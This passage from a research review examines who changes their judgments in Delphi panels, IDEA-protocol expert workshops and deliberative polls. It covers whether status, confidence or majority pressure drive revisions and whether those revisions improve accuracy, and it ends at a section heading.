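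Less accurate students changed their answers more often, as the theory requires. Women changed theirs more often than men, even when Dalkey compared men and women of equal accuracy. The difference was much smaller among students with the highest scores on a test of verbal concepts. Dalkey had no good explanation. Accuracy wasn't the only factor in who changed their answers, even among anonymous students who had no ranks to defend.

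Convergence also made agreement a worse sign of accuracy. In the first round, groups whose answers were more spread out had larger errors on average. After feedback, groups had larger errors than first-round groups with the same spread. Dalkey interpreted this as a sign that the groups had converged too much. Agreement after several rounds therefore warrants less trust than agreement before panel members see one another's answers.

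When a group's first median was already very accurate, changes tended to make it worse, partly because a nearly perfect estimate has little room to improve. Dalkey suggested that if organisers could identify the accurate first-round answers, they might do better to skip the second round for those questions.

Dalkey thought that adding less knowledgeable people to a panel did little harm, since they were more likely to improve between rounds than the well informed. Even the best-informed member lacks some information that others hold, and an answer that pooled everyone's information would be better than that member's own. Dalkey added that the experiments could not show how much of this information reached the final estimate.

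These panellists were students answering almanac questions, and none was an expert in the subjects covered. *Delphi* (1991), a critical review, criticizes laboratory Delphi studies in general for not controlling how much panellists know relative to one another. This literature is therefore poorly suited to studying mixed panels with known differences in knowledge, the comparison most relevant to experts and generalists.

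### Confidence, and whether it reflects rank

If accurate panellists tend to keep their estimates between rounds, the natural explanation is confidence. A panellist who remembers reading the figure last week feels surer than one who guessed, and so is less likely to change the estimate.

Bolger and Wright object that a panellist's confidence may reflect status and be a poor guide to expertise. Anonymity was supposed to remove the influence of status, and it partly does, since nobody can see that an estimate of 40% came from a professor. But a professor who is used to deference may still feel sure of the estimate and refuse to change it. If the organiser circulates confidence ratings, the professor may also give a high one, and others will move toward the estimate.

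On a panel of experts and generalists, this could produce the pattern that the theory of errors predicts. The experts hold out, the generalists change their estimates, and the median moves toward the experts. An organiser would probably conclude that the experts held out because they knew more, and might be right. Without resolved questions, however, the organiser could not rule out that they held out because people normally listen to them.

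The RAND data give the objection some support. Dalkey asked students to rate their confidence or competence from 1 to 5 and found that the more self-assured never made up a more accurate subgroup. The correlation between self-rating and accuracy ranged from 0.07 in one group to 0.65 in another, so self-ratings are useless to an organiser who doesn't know which kind of group is on the panel.

However, when a group's average confidence rating for a question was high, its error on that question tended to be small, and separate groups largely agreed about which questions deserved confidence. Differences in self-assurance between people largely cancel out in the group average. This suggests a partial answer to Bolger and Wright, which is that an organiser can use confidence to decide which of the panel's estimates to trust, while ignoring it when deciding which panellists to trust.

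In 2011, Bolger and colleagues studied opinion change among people forecasting Australian rules football matches. According to *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023), that study supported the idea that people who lack confidence are the ones who change their minds. However, it scored the forecasts against the expectations of expert pundits, not the results of the matches. It can therefore show that unsure people moved, and perhaps that they moved toward expert opinion, but it cannot show whether the experts were right.

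There is also some evidence that professional standing does not determine who changes a rating when participants are anonymous. *Consensus in the Delphi method* (Barrios, Guilera and colleagues, 2020) reports five Delphi studies of mental health clinicians from around the world, who had nearly 19 years of experience on average. Neither profession nor years of experience had a significant effect on how often they changed a rating, and nor did age, gender or region. But each panel consisted of a single profession, so the studies could not show whether, for example, psychiatrists give way to nurses. The analysis also left out clinicians' ratings of their own expertise, because these overlapped too much with the other variables.

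### Being outnumbered

Between rounds, each panellist receives a summary showing how many others disagree. Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005) examined majority influence, expertise and confidence in *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures*. Barrios and colleagues cite the paper among several studies in which people who changed their opinion tended to join the majority.

In Barrios and colleagues' own studies, clinicians judged whether each of 160 to 184 aspects of daily functioning was relevant to treating people with schizophrenia. In the last round, they saw what percentage of the panel had said yes in the previous round. Of more than 107,000 ratings, 11.2% changed, and half the participants changed fewer than 8% of theirs.

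That figure is low because most clinicians already agreed with the majority. On items where at least 75% of the panel had said yes, the average clinician disagreed with the panel about 12% of the time, and switched to the majority's answer in nearly half of those cases. Clinicians who already agreed with the panel changed only about 4% of their answers, so a dissenter was roughly ten times as likely to switch as a member of the majority.

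Below 75% support, the trend reversed. Panellists who had called an item relevant were more likely to drop it, and the item lost support in the next round. Barrios and colleagues conclude that views shift toward the majority only when its support is strong. Their instruction to the clinicians to keep the final list as short as possible may have contributed. A clinician who saw that only 60% of colleagues wanted an item had a good reason to cut it, even without deferring to them.

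Far more answers change when panels discuss items online as well as rating them. *Nature and Predictors of Response Changes in Modified-Delphi Panels* covers two such panels with 55 participants, who held a discussion between two rounds of rating, much as in the IDEA protocol for specialist panels. Participants changed 47% of 1,846 responses. Of all responses, 28% moved toward the group's median and 19% moved away from it, so about four in ten changes were away from the median. Recording those changes as zero would make participants look considerably more willing to move toward the median than they were.

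The pull on dissenters improves accuracy when the majority is right. Bolger and Wright worry about cases where a few panellists hold a valid minority view and give it up after seeing the consensus. They argue that the pressure comes partly from the wish to fit in, which anonymity should reduce, and partly from the reasonable belief that many people are less likely to be wrong than one, which anonymity does not affect. An expert who alone knows that a published figure is out of date receives the same feedback as a panellist who is simply mistaken. In an existential risk panel, a lone specialist with unpublished data might be in that position, and so might a generalist who has noticed that the specialists are all relying on one bad base rate.

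Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, conclude that changes of opinion after deliberation are most likely to be appropriate when the group is varied and minority opinion has some protection. A mixed panel of experts and generalists meets the first condition almost by definition. Whether it meets the second depends on how many of each it has. On a panel of twenty generalists and three specialists, the specialists face a strong majority on every question where the two groups disagree, whichever group is right.

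### Reasons instead of numbers

Bolger and Wright propose getting panellists to respond to good arguments instead of the majority view. They suggest that panellists write out their reasoning in detail and that the organiser circulate it in a way that makes everyone weigh each argument, including the unpopular ones. A lone specialist could then explain why the published figure is wrong.

The evidence for this remedy is mixed. According to Barrios and colleagues, people in a 1996 experiment by Rowe and Wright changed their opinions less when they received reasons than when they received statistics. Those fewer changes could still be better ones if statistics mainly pull people toward the median, while reasons move only those who find a good one. Bolger and Wright's argument depends on something like this being true.

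The RAND experiments offer no sign that sharing reasons improves estimates. In one, students whose second answers fell outside the middle half of the first-round answers wrote down their reasons, which the team summarised and sent round before the third answer. A comparison group received only medians and quartiles. The reasons did not make answers more accurate or increase the improvement between rounds. In another experiment, groups that exchanged reasons were most accurate in the second round and got worse afterwards, though Dalkey could not tell whether the reasons caused the decline. The students had little to tell each other beyond further guesses. Dalkey warned that feeding back hard information, which nobody had tried, might work differently.

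McColl's *Some influences upon revisions of judgment* (2010) studied advice outside the Delphi setting. Participants overwhelmingly said they preferred advice that came with reasons, but when they revised their estimates, they discounted it as heavily as advice that gave only numbers. This suggests that the usual lack of reasons is not the only cause of people undervaluing advice. Participants were also poor at telling good advice from bad, and found it demanding to try. By contrast, Bolger and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Von Swol and Sniezek in which reasons greatly increased the acceptance of advice, and written reasons did so more than spoken ones.

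### A test of whether the right people move

Bolger and colleagues (2023) studied these influences together in one experiment. They call a change that makes a person more accurate "virtuous opinion change," a concept they derive from Dalkey's pull of the truth. Because a real Delphi panel of nineteen people yields only one panel's worth of data, they simulated the panels. Thirty people first answered ten yes-or-no questions about near-term events, such as whether Vladimir Putin would send troops into another country's territory, and gave reasons. The researchers then recruited 252 others online, who each answered the same questions, stated a confidence between 50% and 100%, and read 6 to 18 of the first group's answers and reasons.

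The set was rigged so that two thirds of the answers in it were always the opposite of the participant's own. Participants could then change their answer. Half of them saw three different arguments for each side, and the other half saw a single argument for each side in several versions.

Participants changed at most just over one answer in ten. Neither initial confidence nor the variety of arguments predicted who would change an answer, but people who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking did so more often. The size of the simulated panel had a small effect, and panels of about ten produced the fewest changes. None of these factors predicted whether a participant became more accurate, and roughly as many changes made answers better as made them worse.

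The similar number of changes in each direction is weaker evidence against the theory of errors than it first appears, because most participants had been right to begin with. On nine of the ten questions, between 20% and 50% of first answers were wrong. Suppose the typical figure was 30%, and that 10 answers in 100 changed, five in each direction. Then 5 of the 30 wrong answers changed (about 17%), but only 5 of the 70 right ones (about 7%). Participants who were wrong would be more than twice as likely to change their answers as those who were right.

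The experimenters used rigged feedback to tell correct participants that they were outnumbered. In fact, a majority chose the correct answer on eight of the ten questions. In a real panel, the pressure on those questions would have fallen on the minority who were wrong, so accuracy would probably have risen. On any question where the majority was wrong, it would probably have dropped. The study therefore tests how well people resist misleading pressure as much as whether Delphi works.

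Even so, real feedback would have done little to improve the panel's collective answer. If 70% say yes and the others drift toward them, the majority still says yes. Similarly, the median in the earlier example could not change until people crossed the middle.

Two features of the design probably reduced the measured change. Someone whose confidence in "yes" fell from 80% to 55% counted as not having changed, though that could be a large concession by the measure of yield. The majority was also only two-thirds, below the 75% at which clinicians in the schizophrenia studies began to follow the group. Bolger and colleagues suggest that a larger majority, or answers on a continuous scale, might have produced more change. They also note that answers often change substantially between rounds in real Delphi surveys.

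On the ninth question, changes for the worse clearly outnumbered changes for the better, so the arguments for the wrong answer had been more persuasive. Bolger and colleagues think forecasting may be especially prone to this, because an event can fail to happen even when the best arguments available beforehand suggested it would. Good arguments are probably a better guide when panellists estimate a quantity that already exists.

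### Patients and clinicians

Medical researchers use Delphi panels to choose a *core outcome set*, an agreed list of outcomes, such as survival or incontinence, that every trial of treatments for a given disease should report. Clinicians and patients both rate the candidate outcomes. No later event can show that a rating was wrong, so these panels can't be used to measure accuracy. But the two groups have different kinds of knowledge and see each other's answers, which is rare in the forecasting experiments.

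Delphi organisers have to decide whose answers each participant sees. In 2016 Brookes and colleagues published three randomised trials, each nested inside a Delphi survey, comparing feedback from a participant's own group with feedback from several groups. Fish and colleagues report that showing each group's scores separately slightly increased the number of outcomes that reached consensus. MacLennan and colleagues ran a similar trial comparing feedback from peers only, from several groups separately and from all groups combined, and found no evidence of a difference.

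Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020), in *"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, suggest two explanations for that null result. The groups may have agreed too much from the start, or the patients, who made up two thirds of the participants, may not have used other people's scores.

Their own study supports the second explanation. They used three Delphi surveys, on anal, stomach and prostate cancer, in which 967 people completed two rounds. Participants scored each outcome from 1 to 9, saw how patients and clinicians had scored it, and scored it again. When participants moved a score between the categories "not important", "important" and "critically important", the software prompted them for a reason. In the prostate survey, the prompt appeared only once, at the end. Four researchers sorted the 2,298 answers by theme.

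Fish and colleagues found that the most common reason for changing a score, at 23% of the answers they could classify, was having had time to reflect. Next, at 21%, was what they call vicarious thinking, or trying to see an outcome's importance from someone else's point of view. Other frequent reasons concerned the outcome's effect on people's lives or its importance relative to other items. Most participants who explained a change did not mention the other side, so counting every changed score in a Delphi study as a response to feedback would greatly overstate how much people yield.

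| Survey | Clinicians who moved a score across a boundary | Patients who did | Vicarious thinking among clinicians' reasons | Among patients' reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anal cancer | 86 of 93 | 46 of 54 | 48% | 13% |
| Stomach cancer | 365 of 478 | 129 of 184 | 18% | 6% |
| Prostate cancer | 18 of 49 | 77 of 109 | 67% | 21% |

Clinicians were not consistently more likely than patients to change their scores. In two surveys, a slightly larger share of clinicians than of patients moved a score across a boundary, and in the third a far smaller share did. The two groups explained their changes differently in all three surveys, with clinicians mentioning other people's perspectives about three times as often as patients, relative to the number of reasons each group gave.

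The two groups also differed in whose scores they mentioned. Across the three surveys, clinicians said 97 times that patients' scores had influenced them and 12 times that other clinicians' scores had. Patients cited clinicians' scores four times. These counts are incomplete because about half of the participants who mentioned others' scores did not specify whose, but the imbalance is large. Patients often gave their own experience as a reason, and clinicians never did.

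In these surveys the professionals say they yield to the lay participants. The question is how much an outcome matters to people who have the disease, and patients know more about that than clinicians do. Clinicians seem to treat patients' scores as evidence, while a patient who has lived with a side effect may see little reason to change their rating of its importance because an oncologist rated it lower. Dalkey mentions some evidence that people hardly converge after feedback when they are reporting personal feelings, which fits the patients rather well.

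The reasons are self-reported, and Fish and colleagues caution that people may not know why they changed their minds, or may write what they think researchers want to hear. Clinicians, for example, have an incentive to say that patients' views matter. Many participants gave no reason. In the stomach cancer survey, 191 of the 494 who crossed a boundary gave one, and the prostate survey has only 18 reasons from clinicians. The figures also count the people who moved without measuring the distance between the groups before and after, so they do not show how far either group yielded.

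Patients do sometimes move toward clinicians, particularly when clinicians explain their reasoning. Fish and colleagues describe a Delphi survey on kidney transplants by Sautenet and colleagues, in which participants could write comments. Each group moved on the part of the question that the other knew more about. Patients and carers raised some scores after health professionals' comments made them aware of risks, and the professionals came to take the effect of certain outcomes on patients more seriously.

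## Specialist panels: professional status and accuracy after discussion

Researchers at the University of Melbourne tested whether specialists with high professional standing, who may resist changing their judgments on a Delphi panel, are more accurate than their colleagues. They also developed a procedure for running panels that does not use reputation to identify the best judges.

### Reputation and accuracy in six workshops

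For *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 people in fields such as medicine, epidemiology, animal and plant health, and ecology. Participants ranged from relative novices to people with up to 50 years of experience.

Participants recorded their years of relevant experience, publications and qualifications, and briefly introduced themselves to the group. They then privately scored themselves and everyone else from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to answer test questions on the workshop's subject. The average score a person received from the others measured their status.

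The test had five to ten questions about quantities and probabilities, drawn from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulatory databases. The organisers therefore knew the answers, but participants mostly had to estimate them. The participants answered privately, saw everyone's answers on a graph, discussed the differences with a facilitator, and answered again privately.

Participants agreed closely about who the experts were, with a correlation of 0.85 between self-scores and peer scores across the workshops. The link held even where most participants had not met before. Status rose with years of experience in every workshop, but its links with publications and qualifications were less consistent.

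To measure accuracy, the researchers rescaled each question so that the lowest value among the answers and the truth became 0 and the highest became 1. A person's error on a question was then

error = |log₁₀((truth + 1) / (estimate + 1))|

A perfect answer scores 0 and the worst possible answer scores about 0.3. The table shows how status correlated with accuracy. Burgman and colleagues correlated status with error, so the signs here are reversed. A positive figure means that people with higher status were more accurate.

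| Workshop | People | Questions | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 10 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity | 24 | 10 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| Frog biology | 13 | 8 | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 6 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 8 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

None of these correlations was statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that peer status cannot identify the accurate members of a group. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a moderate link could easily fail to reach significance in workshops this small. A correlation must reach about 0.40 to be significant in a group of 25, and about 0.55 in a group of 13. The average across all six, weighted by group size, is about 0.18 both before and after discussion. The tests were short, so luck affected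 each person's score, which probably makes the link look weaker than it is.

Even so, a correlation of 0.18 is little help in choosing whom to believe. If status and accuracy both roughly follow a bell curve, the higher-status member of a random pair will be the more accurate one about 56% of the time. Wintle and colleagues, whose experiment is described below, cite a similar finding from Philip Tetlock's long-running study of experts, in which professional background and status did not predict accuracy but thinking style did.

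Average accuracy improved after discussion in all six workshops. In the frog biology workshop, several of the most experienced participants improved substantially after hearing other opinions, so higher status went from a slight disadvantage to an advantage. In the first workshop, the higher-status members lost their early lead, as would happen if the others gained more from the discussion.

In five of the six workshops, the group's average answer after discussion was about as accurate as that of its most highly regarded member, or more accurate. In the risk analysis workshop, the most highly regarded member was the second most accurate and did slightly better than the group average. Each group had at least one person who was consistently fairly accurate, but Burgman and colleagues argue that only testing could have identified that person.

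### The IDEA protocol

The Melbourne researchers turned this workshop format into the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which is derived from the Delphi method.

**Investigate.** Each panellist studies the question and privately makes an estimate. For a quantity, they give, in order, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and how confident they are that the range contains the true value. This order is meant to reduce overconfidence. The organiser converts the ranges to the same confidence level, usually 80%, so that panellists can compare them. For example, a range of 4 to 20 with a best guess of 10 and 60% confidence would become about 2 to 23, because the distance from the best guess to each end is multiplied by 80/60.

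In the discussion stage, panellists see one another's estimates without names and discuss why they differ, in person or by email. The facilitator asks for evidence and counterarguments and clears up ambiguous wording, but doesn't try to get the group to agree.

**Estimate.** Each panellist privately gives a second estimate.

**Aggregate.** The organiser combines the second estimates mathematically, often by taking their average.

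The private second estimate lets a senior panellist change their mind without anyone noticing. Status can still have more influence than in a Delphi study, though, because in a face-to-face discussion everyone knows who is making each argument.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, explain why the organisers recruit so broadly. They count anyone who knows enough to understand the questions as an expert. Selecting on credentials produces panels of similar people with similar biases, and can exclude knowledgeable people who lack a title. If credentials barely predict accuracy, a panel loses little by relaxing credential requirements and gains members whose errors are more likely to cancel out.

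In *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) describe an early trial that used the protocol to forecast geopolitical events. They report that it performed well relative to a simple average of forecasts and a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens.

### Forecasts for the Great Barrier Reef

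Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol on 14 future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish on one reef and the number of days the water would exceed 28°C. They could eventually score the estimates for 13 of these events. In 2016, 76 people made first estimates by email, and the researchers randomly assigned them to eight groups. After ten days of discussion, 58 of them gave second estimates.

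Status was again a poor predictor of accuracy. Professors and others with the title "Dr" did no better than people without it, and people who had previously given expert advice on the reef did no better than those who had not. People's ratings of their own expertise in five subject areas were at most weakly linked to their accuracy in those areas.

Hemming and colleagues had also asked participants to name people they considered experts, and non-experts who might have some insight. The 13 participants named as experts may have been slightly more accurate than the 6 in the second category, but the samples were too small to tell. The most accurate participants had joined the study by other routes. Colleagues named men as experts more than twice as often as women (85 to 37), although the women who took part were more accurate on average. After conversion, the men's 80% ranges contained the truth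 61% of the time, and the women's 81%. The researchers did not know the share of men in the field, so the imbalance in nominations may reflect who works there.

Participants mostly kept their first answers, changing their best guess on a median of 3 of the 13 questions. When they changed a guess, the new one was closer to the truth about two thirds of the time. Of the 44 people who changed at least one best guess, 36 became more accurate overall. The table gives the errors on the same scale as before.

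| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Median participant | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Median group average | 0.031 | 0.027 |

On a question whose true answer is at the bottom of the range, an error of 0.042 means the guess was off by about 10% of the range, and 0.027 means it was off by about 6%. The average of a group's first guesses was more accurate than the median participant's guess after ten days of discussion. Averaging therefore improved accuracy more than discussion did, though combining the two was most accurate.

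Some of the improvement came from people correcting misreadings of the question. One participant had estimated 60 starfish per survey tow after confusing the measure with the percentage of coral cover, then changed the answer to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. This person moved a long way toward the group without deferring to anyone's expertise. The study had no control group, so some of the gains may have come just from taking a second look.

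### Forecasting whether research will replicate

The largest test of the protocol is repliCATS, short for Collaborative Assessments for Trustworthy Science. Participants estimate the probability that a published finding in the social and behavioural sciences will replicate, meaning that a new study will find a statistically significant effect in the same direction. DARPA, a US defence research agency, funded the project to create a benchmark for automated tools.

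Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) report a validation experiment in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*. The 25 participants, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology, worked in groups of five to judge 25 findings that other teams had already tried to replicate. Their average forecast was on the correct side of 50% for 21 of the findings.

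Discussion lowered the average participant's Brier score by 0.03, a modest improvement given that first-round scores ranged from 0.127 to 0.251. Of the 25 people, 20 became more accurate. Of the 625 individual forecasts, 254 improved, 121 got worse and 250 stayed the same. About 68% of the changes were improvements, nearly the same share as on the Great Barrier Reef.

Participants in the experiment rated their own expertise in each finding's field from 1 to 7. Those with higher average ratings changed their forecasts less, by about one percentage point for each extra point of self-rated expertise. This effect is small, since participants' average movement ranged from 3 to 15 percentage points. The forecasts of people who rated themselves lower also improved more.

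People who considered themselves more expert overall were more reluctant to revise their estimates but no more accurate. On individual findings, higher self-rated expertise went with slightly smaller errors, but the link fell just short of statistical significance. Education and publications did not predict accuracy. Participants who had preregistered a study, publishing its plan before collecting data, were more accurate, though this was one of many characteristics the researchers checked. More accurate participants were also more likely to write that a finding lay outside their area of expertise.

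The replications were already public, and a few participants' comments suggested they knew some of the outcomes. Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, also warn that psychologists judging mostly psychology papers may have had an unusual advantage. In a later test on 37 new replications of papers from a set of 3,000, accuracy fell to 68%. According to *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, a prediction market did about as well, at 73%.

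### Beginners and experienced researchers

*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) compares beginners, who were undergraduates, with experienced participants, who were mostly doctoral students and researchers. The experienced participants were practised at evaluating social science, but none specialised in all the topics. Beginners and experienced participants worked in separate groups and judged 100 claims from early papers about the pandemic. Researchers then ran adequately powered replications of 29 of the claims.

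Beginners changed their forecasts about five percentage points more than experienced participants did. The two groups never met, so this cannot have been deference. People with less experience seem to move more regardless of who else is present, perhaps because they hold their first estimates less firmly. So when newcomers move most in a mixed panel, they are not necessarily deferring to status.

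Before discussion, the experienced groups classified 69% of the 29 claims correctly and the beginner groups 59%. Afterwards, the experienced groups got 64% right and the beginners 66%. The beginners' apparent gain and the experienced groups' apparent loss each amount to only one or two claims. On a finer measure, the distance between each forecast and the outcome, experienced participants and beginners did not differ significantly before or after discussion.

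Neither kind of group was impressively accurate. Nineteen of the 29 claims replicated, so predicting success every time would have been right 66% of the time. Beginners were more optimistic than experienced participants and became more so after discussion. Because most of the claims replicated, that shift may account for some of their gain in accuracy.

### Deferring to status and deferring to knowledge

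The laboratory pairs were wrong to weight both partners equally, but specialists on a panel rarely know which of them is the better judge. If the higher-status member of a pair is the better judge only 56% of the time, it is sensible to give the two nearly equal weight, and a panel that defers to its most senior member loses useful information from everyone else.

A panel is likely to move toward its senior members' views, with lower-status members revising their judgments more. How expert people think they are closely matches their reputations, and in the repliCATS experiment, people who thought themselves more expert revised their judgments less.

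Moving toward the group does not necessarily make lower-status members less accurate. A group's average is usually more accurate than most of its members, so almost anyone who moves toward it can expect to improve, and the repliCATS participants who moved most improved most. Those who miss out are mainly the people who don't move. The experienced frog biologists who revised their answers became substantially more accurate, which suggests that other senior specialists could improve by moving more than they usually do.

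A specialist can also give others a good reason to change their forecasts, regardless of rank. One repliCATS participant lowered a forecast from 70% to 50% after the discussion revealed a mismatch they had missed between a paper's sample size and its reported statistics. Another raised their lower bound because others in the group knew the area better and sounded more confident in the study's design. That participant relied on the others' reputation for knowledge, which the workshops suggest is a weak guide to accuracy. Wintle and colleagues found that discussion most often served to correct or clarify people's understanding of the claim.

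A panel that wants to give some members more weight could test them first. Hemming and colleagues cite a review of 73 studies that found that weighting experts by how well they answer test questions can improve a group's judgments. But the test has to measure the right skill. In the repliCATS experiment, a 22-question quiz on statistics and research practice predicted accuracy only weakly, with each correct answer predicting an improvement of about 0.006 in Brier score.

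### How far this carries over to generalists

Nearly all of these panellists were specialists, trainees or people in neighbouring fields. The studies therefore show that famous ecologists are not reliably more accurate than obscure ones, but not that ecologists are no better than outsiders. Burgman and colleagues note that experts generally estimate facts in their own field better than laypeople do. A generalist forecaster on a panel of virologists therefore has good reason to listen to them, but less reason to give the most eminent one extra weight.

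Specialists can still have blind spots about their own field. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, compared cancer researchers' forecasts for studies within and outside their identified area of expertise. Their average Brier score was 0.61 within it and 0.52 outside it, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. They also gave high probabilities of success more often in their own area. The difference between the two average scores was not quite statistically significant, and because all five replications failed, more optimistic forecasts could only score worse.

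The test questions also differ from the forecasts that experts and generalists most often dispute. Most of Burgman's questions had answers that somebody already knew, the repliCATS findings came with a paper to inspect, and even the reef forecasts resolved within months. Experience improves judgment in fields such as weather forecasting, where forecasters quickly learn whether they were right. For events decades away, seniority is probably an even weaker guide to accuracy than it was in the workshops.

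## Deliberative polls: citizens who question experts

In a *deliberative poll*, a random sample of citizens answer a questionnaire, spend a few days reading, arguing and questioning experts, and then answer the questionnaire again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the format to show what the public would think about an issue if people had more time and information. Participants usually know far less about the subject than the members of a specialist panel, so the polls can measure how much lay people change their views after hearing experts. They rarely measure whether the experts change theirs.

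### From the first questionnaire to the second

Fishkin and two colleagues ran the first deliberative poll in Manchester in April 1994, on what Britain should do about crime. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell (2002), in *Considered Opinions*, describe its steps, which later polls have largely followed:

1. Interviewers questioned a random sample of 869 registered voters about crime policy and invited them to a weekend in Manchester, with expenses paid and a fee of £50. In the end, 301 came.
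2. Participants received a booklet setting out the main proposals, with arguments for and against.
3. The organisers randomly divided participants into 20 small groups, which met for five and a half hours over the weekend. Trained moderators made sure that competing arguments came up.
4. Between group sessions, participants put questions to panels of opposing experts for three hours and to politicians from the three main parties for two.
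5. At the end, participants filled in the same questionnaire again.

Answers to the questionnaire are confidential, and the groups don't vote or try to agree. Organisers discourage participants from announcing which policy they prefer.

A deliberative poll's results represent the public only if its participants resemble the people who don't attend. Before South Korea's 2017 poll on nuclear reactors, Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why deliberative polling?* advised the government to compare the attitudes of participants and non-participants as well as their demographics. In the Manchester poll, the two groups differed significantly on only 14 of 102 items, but participants were 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to answer several of the knowledge questions correctly.

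After accepting the invitation, many participants began following crime news and talking about it at home, which was part of the poll's effect. But the Manchester poll had no randomly assigned control group, so a change in the national mood about crime would have looked the same as an effect of the poll. Several later polls reduced this problem by telephoning a separate random sample at about the time of the second questionnaire.

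### Crime in Manchester

Average opinion changed significantly on 35 of the 52 items. On a scale from 1 to 5, support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19, while support for the right to silence under police questioning rose from 2.81 to 3.19. Average support for the death penalty barely moved, from 3.80 to 3.79, but only 58% of participants gave the same answer both times, so the others must have moved in opposite directions and cancelled out.

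The organisers chose experts who disagreed, so any change in opinion brought participants closer to some of them and further from others. Luskin and colleagues, who attended, thought many participants had absorbed the facts about the cost of prison and the arguments that it may not work. They also recall that the experts who defended suspects' rights asked people to imagine being wrongly accused. Participants probably moved toward these experts, but nobody can calculate how much they yielded, because the experts never received the questionnaire that would have recorded their positions.

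Changes on this scale are common. According to Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions*, Fishkin found significant change on 72% of 58 attitude measures across nine national polls.

### Natural gas in Tanzania

A 2015 poll in Tanzania had a control group, which the Manchester poll lacked. Tanzania had discovered natural gas worth roughly fifteen times its GDP, and Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, studied what citizens wanted to do with the money. They surveyed 2,001 adults and showed 702 of them, chosen at random, a half-hour video on the policy options. They then invited 401 of the 702, again chosen at random, to spend two days in Dar es Salaam holding small-group discussions and questioning experts, and 370 came. Weeks later, interviewers telephoned the whole sample and reached 93% of it.

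The table gives the average effect of each treatment compared with the control group, in standard deviations.

| | Video only | Video and deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Support for exporting gas | −0.02 | 0.27 |
| Support for saving the revenue | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Support for paying cash to citizens | −0.01 | −0.29 |
| Support for social services over infrastructure | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Support for transparency and oversight | 0.02 | 0.14 |
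| Score on a quiz about the gas discovery | 0.13 | 0.33 |

The video taught people a little but didn't change their opinions. The two-day event changed opinions on exports, cash payments and social services, and probably on transparency. Sandefur and colleagues attribute these changes to deliberation itself. But participants both talked to other citizens and questioned experts, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Participants may have yielded to the experts or to one another, or changed their minds through their own reasoning.

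Participants moved toward expert opinion on some questions but not others. Economists whom the researchers consulted thought Tanzania would gain from exporting its gas, and participants moved toward that view. The International Monetary Fund's traditional advice is to save most of such a windfall, but both before and after the event, participants wanted to spend it. Some economists now also favour early spending in poor countries. Participants moved away from economists' proposal to use cash payments as a remedy for corruption.

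### Reactors in South Korea

In 2017 South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, promised to let citizens decide whether to finish Shin-Gori 5 and 6, two nuclear reactors he had campaigned on halting. They were already 28.8% complete. Organisers surveyed 20,006 people by telephone and selected 500 of the 5,047 who agreed to continue. In October, 471 of them attended three days of expert presentations, small-group discussion and questions.

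In the final Korean survey, 59.5% wanted to resume construction and 40.5% wanted to stop it for good (Kim and Yim 2018, *Compensation to Local Residents*). Support for construction had risen during the process, according to Matsui (2020), who compares it with a 2012 Japanese deliberative poll in which support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly. So hearing nuclear experts doesn't reliably make people more favourable to nuclear power. The comparison is loose, though, because the Japanese were choosing energy goals for 2030 a year after the Fukushima accident, while the Koreans were deciding whether to finish two half-built reactors.

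The Korean experts disputed whether the process was balanced. The two camps wrote the briefing book together, and the Korean Nuclear Society (2017), which wanted construction to resume, complained that the other camp's chapters contained errors. It said the other camp had accepted 2 of the 19 objections its own side raised, printed 5 as footnotes, and left the remaining 12 disputed statements in the book as if they were facts. The society was a party to the argument, so its count is not neutral. Still, citizens had to learn from a book whose expert authors disagreed about the facts.

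Kim and Yim, who work at a Korean technical university, suspect recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to what one heard last. When the final survey asked what the government should do next, participants mentioned local residents and businesses more often than electricity supply. Many wanted compensation for residents, a subject that had taken up about five seconds of the online lectures. The camp that opposed construction had raised it in a presentation just before the survey. Recency bias is a plausible explanation, but participants may also have been thinking about the residents for weeks. If there was such an effect, it didn't decide the main question, since the side that gave this presentation lost.

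Participants who thought the process was fair changed their opinions more, according to *The Effects and Antecedents of Perceived Fairness in the Deliberative Process* (2021), which analyses the same poll. Trust in the organisers may make people more willing to yield. People who changed their minds may also think better of the process that persuaded them.

Opinions moved much further in a later Korean poll of 469 participants on electoral reform. Stanford CDDRL's *National Deliberative Poll® in South Korea Shows Wide Support for Electoral Reform* reports that support for electing more members of parliament by proportional representation rose from 27% to 70%. Many people have probably never thought much about electoral systems, so they would change their minds more easily than on the death penalty.

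### Whether advantaged participants pull the others toward them

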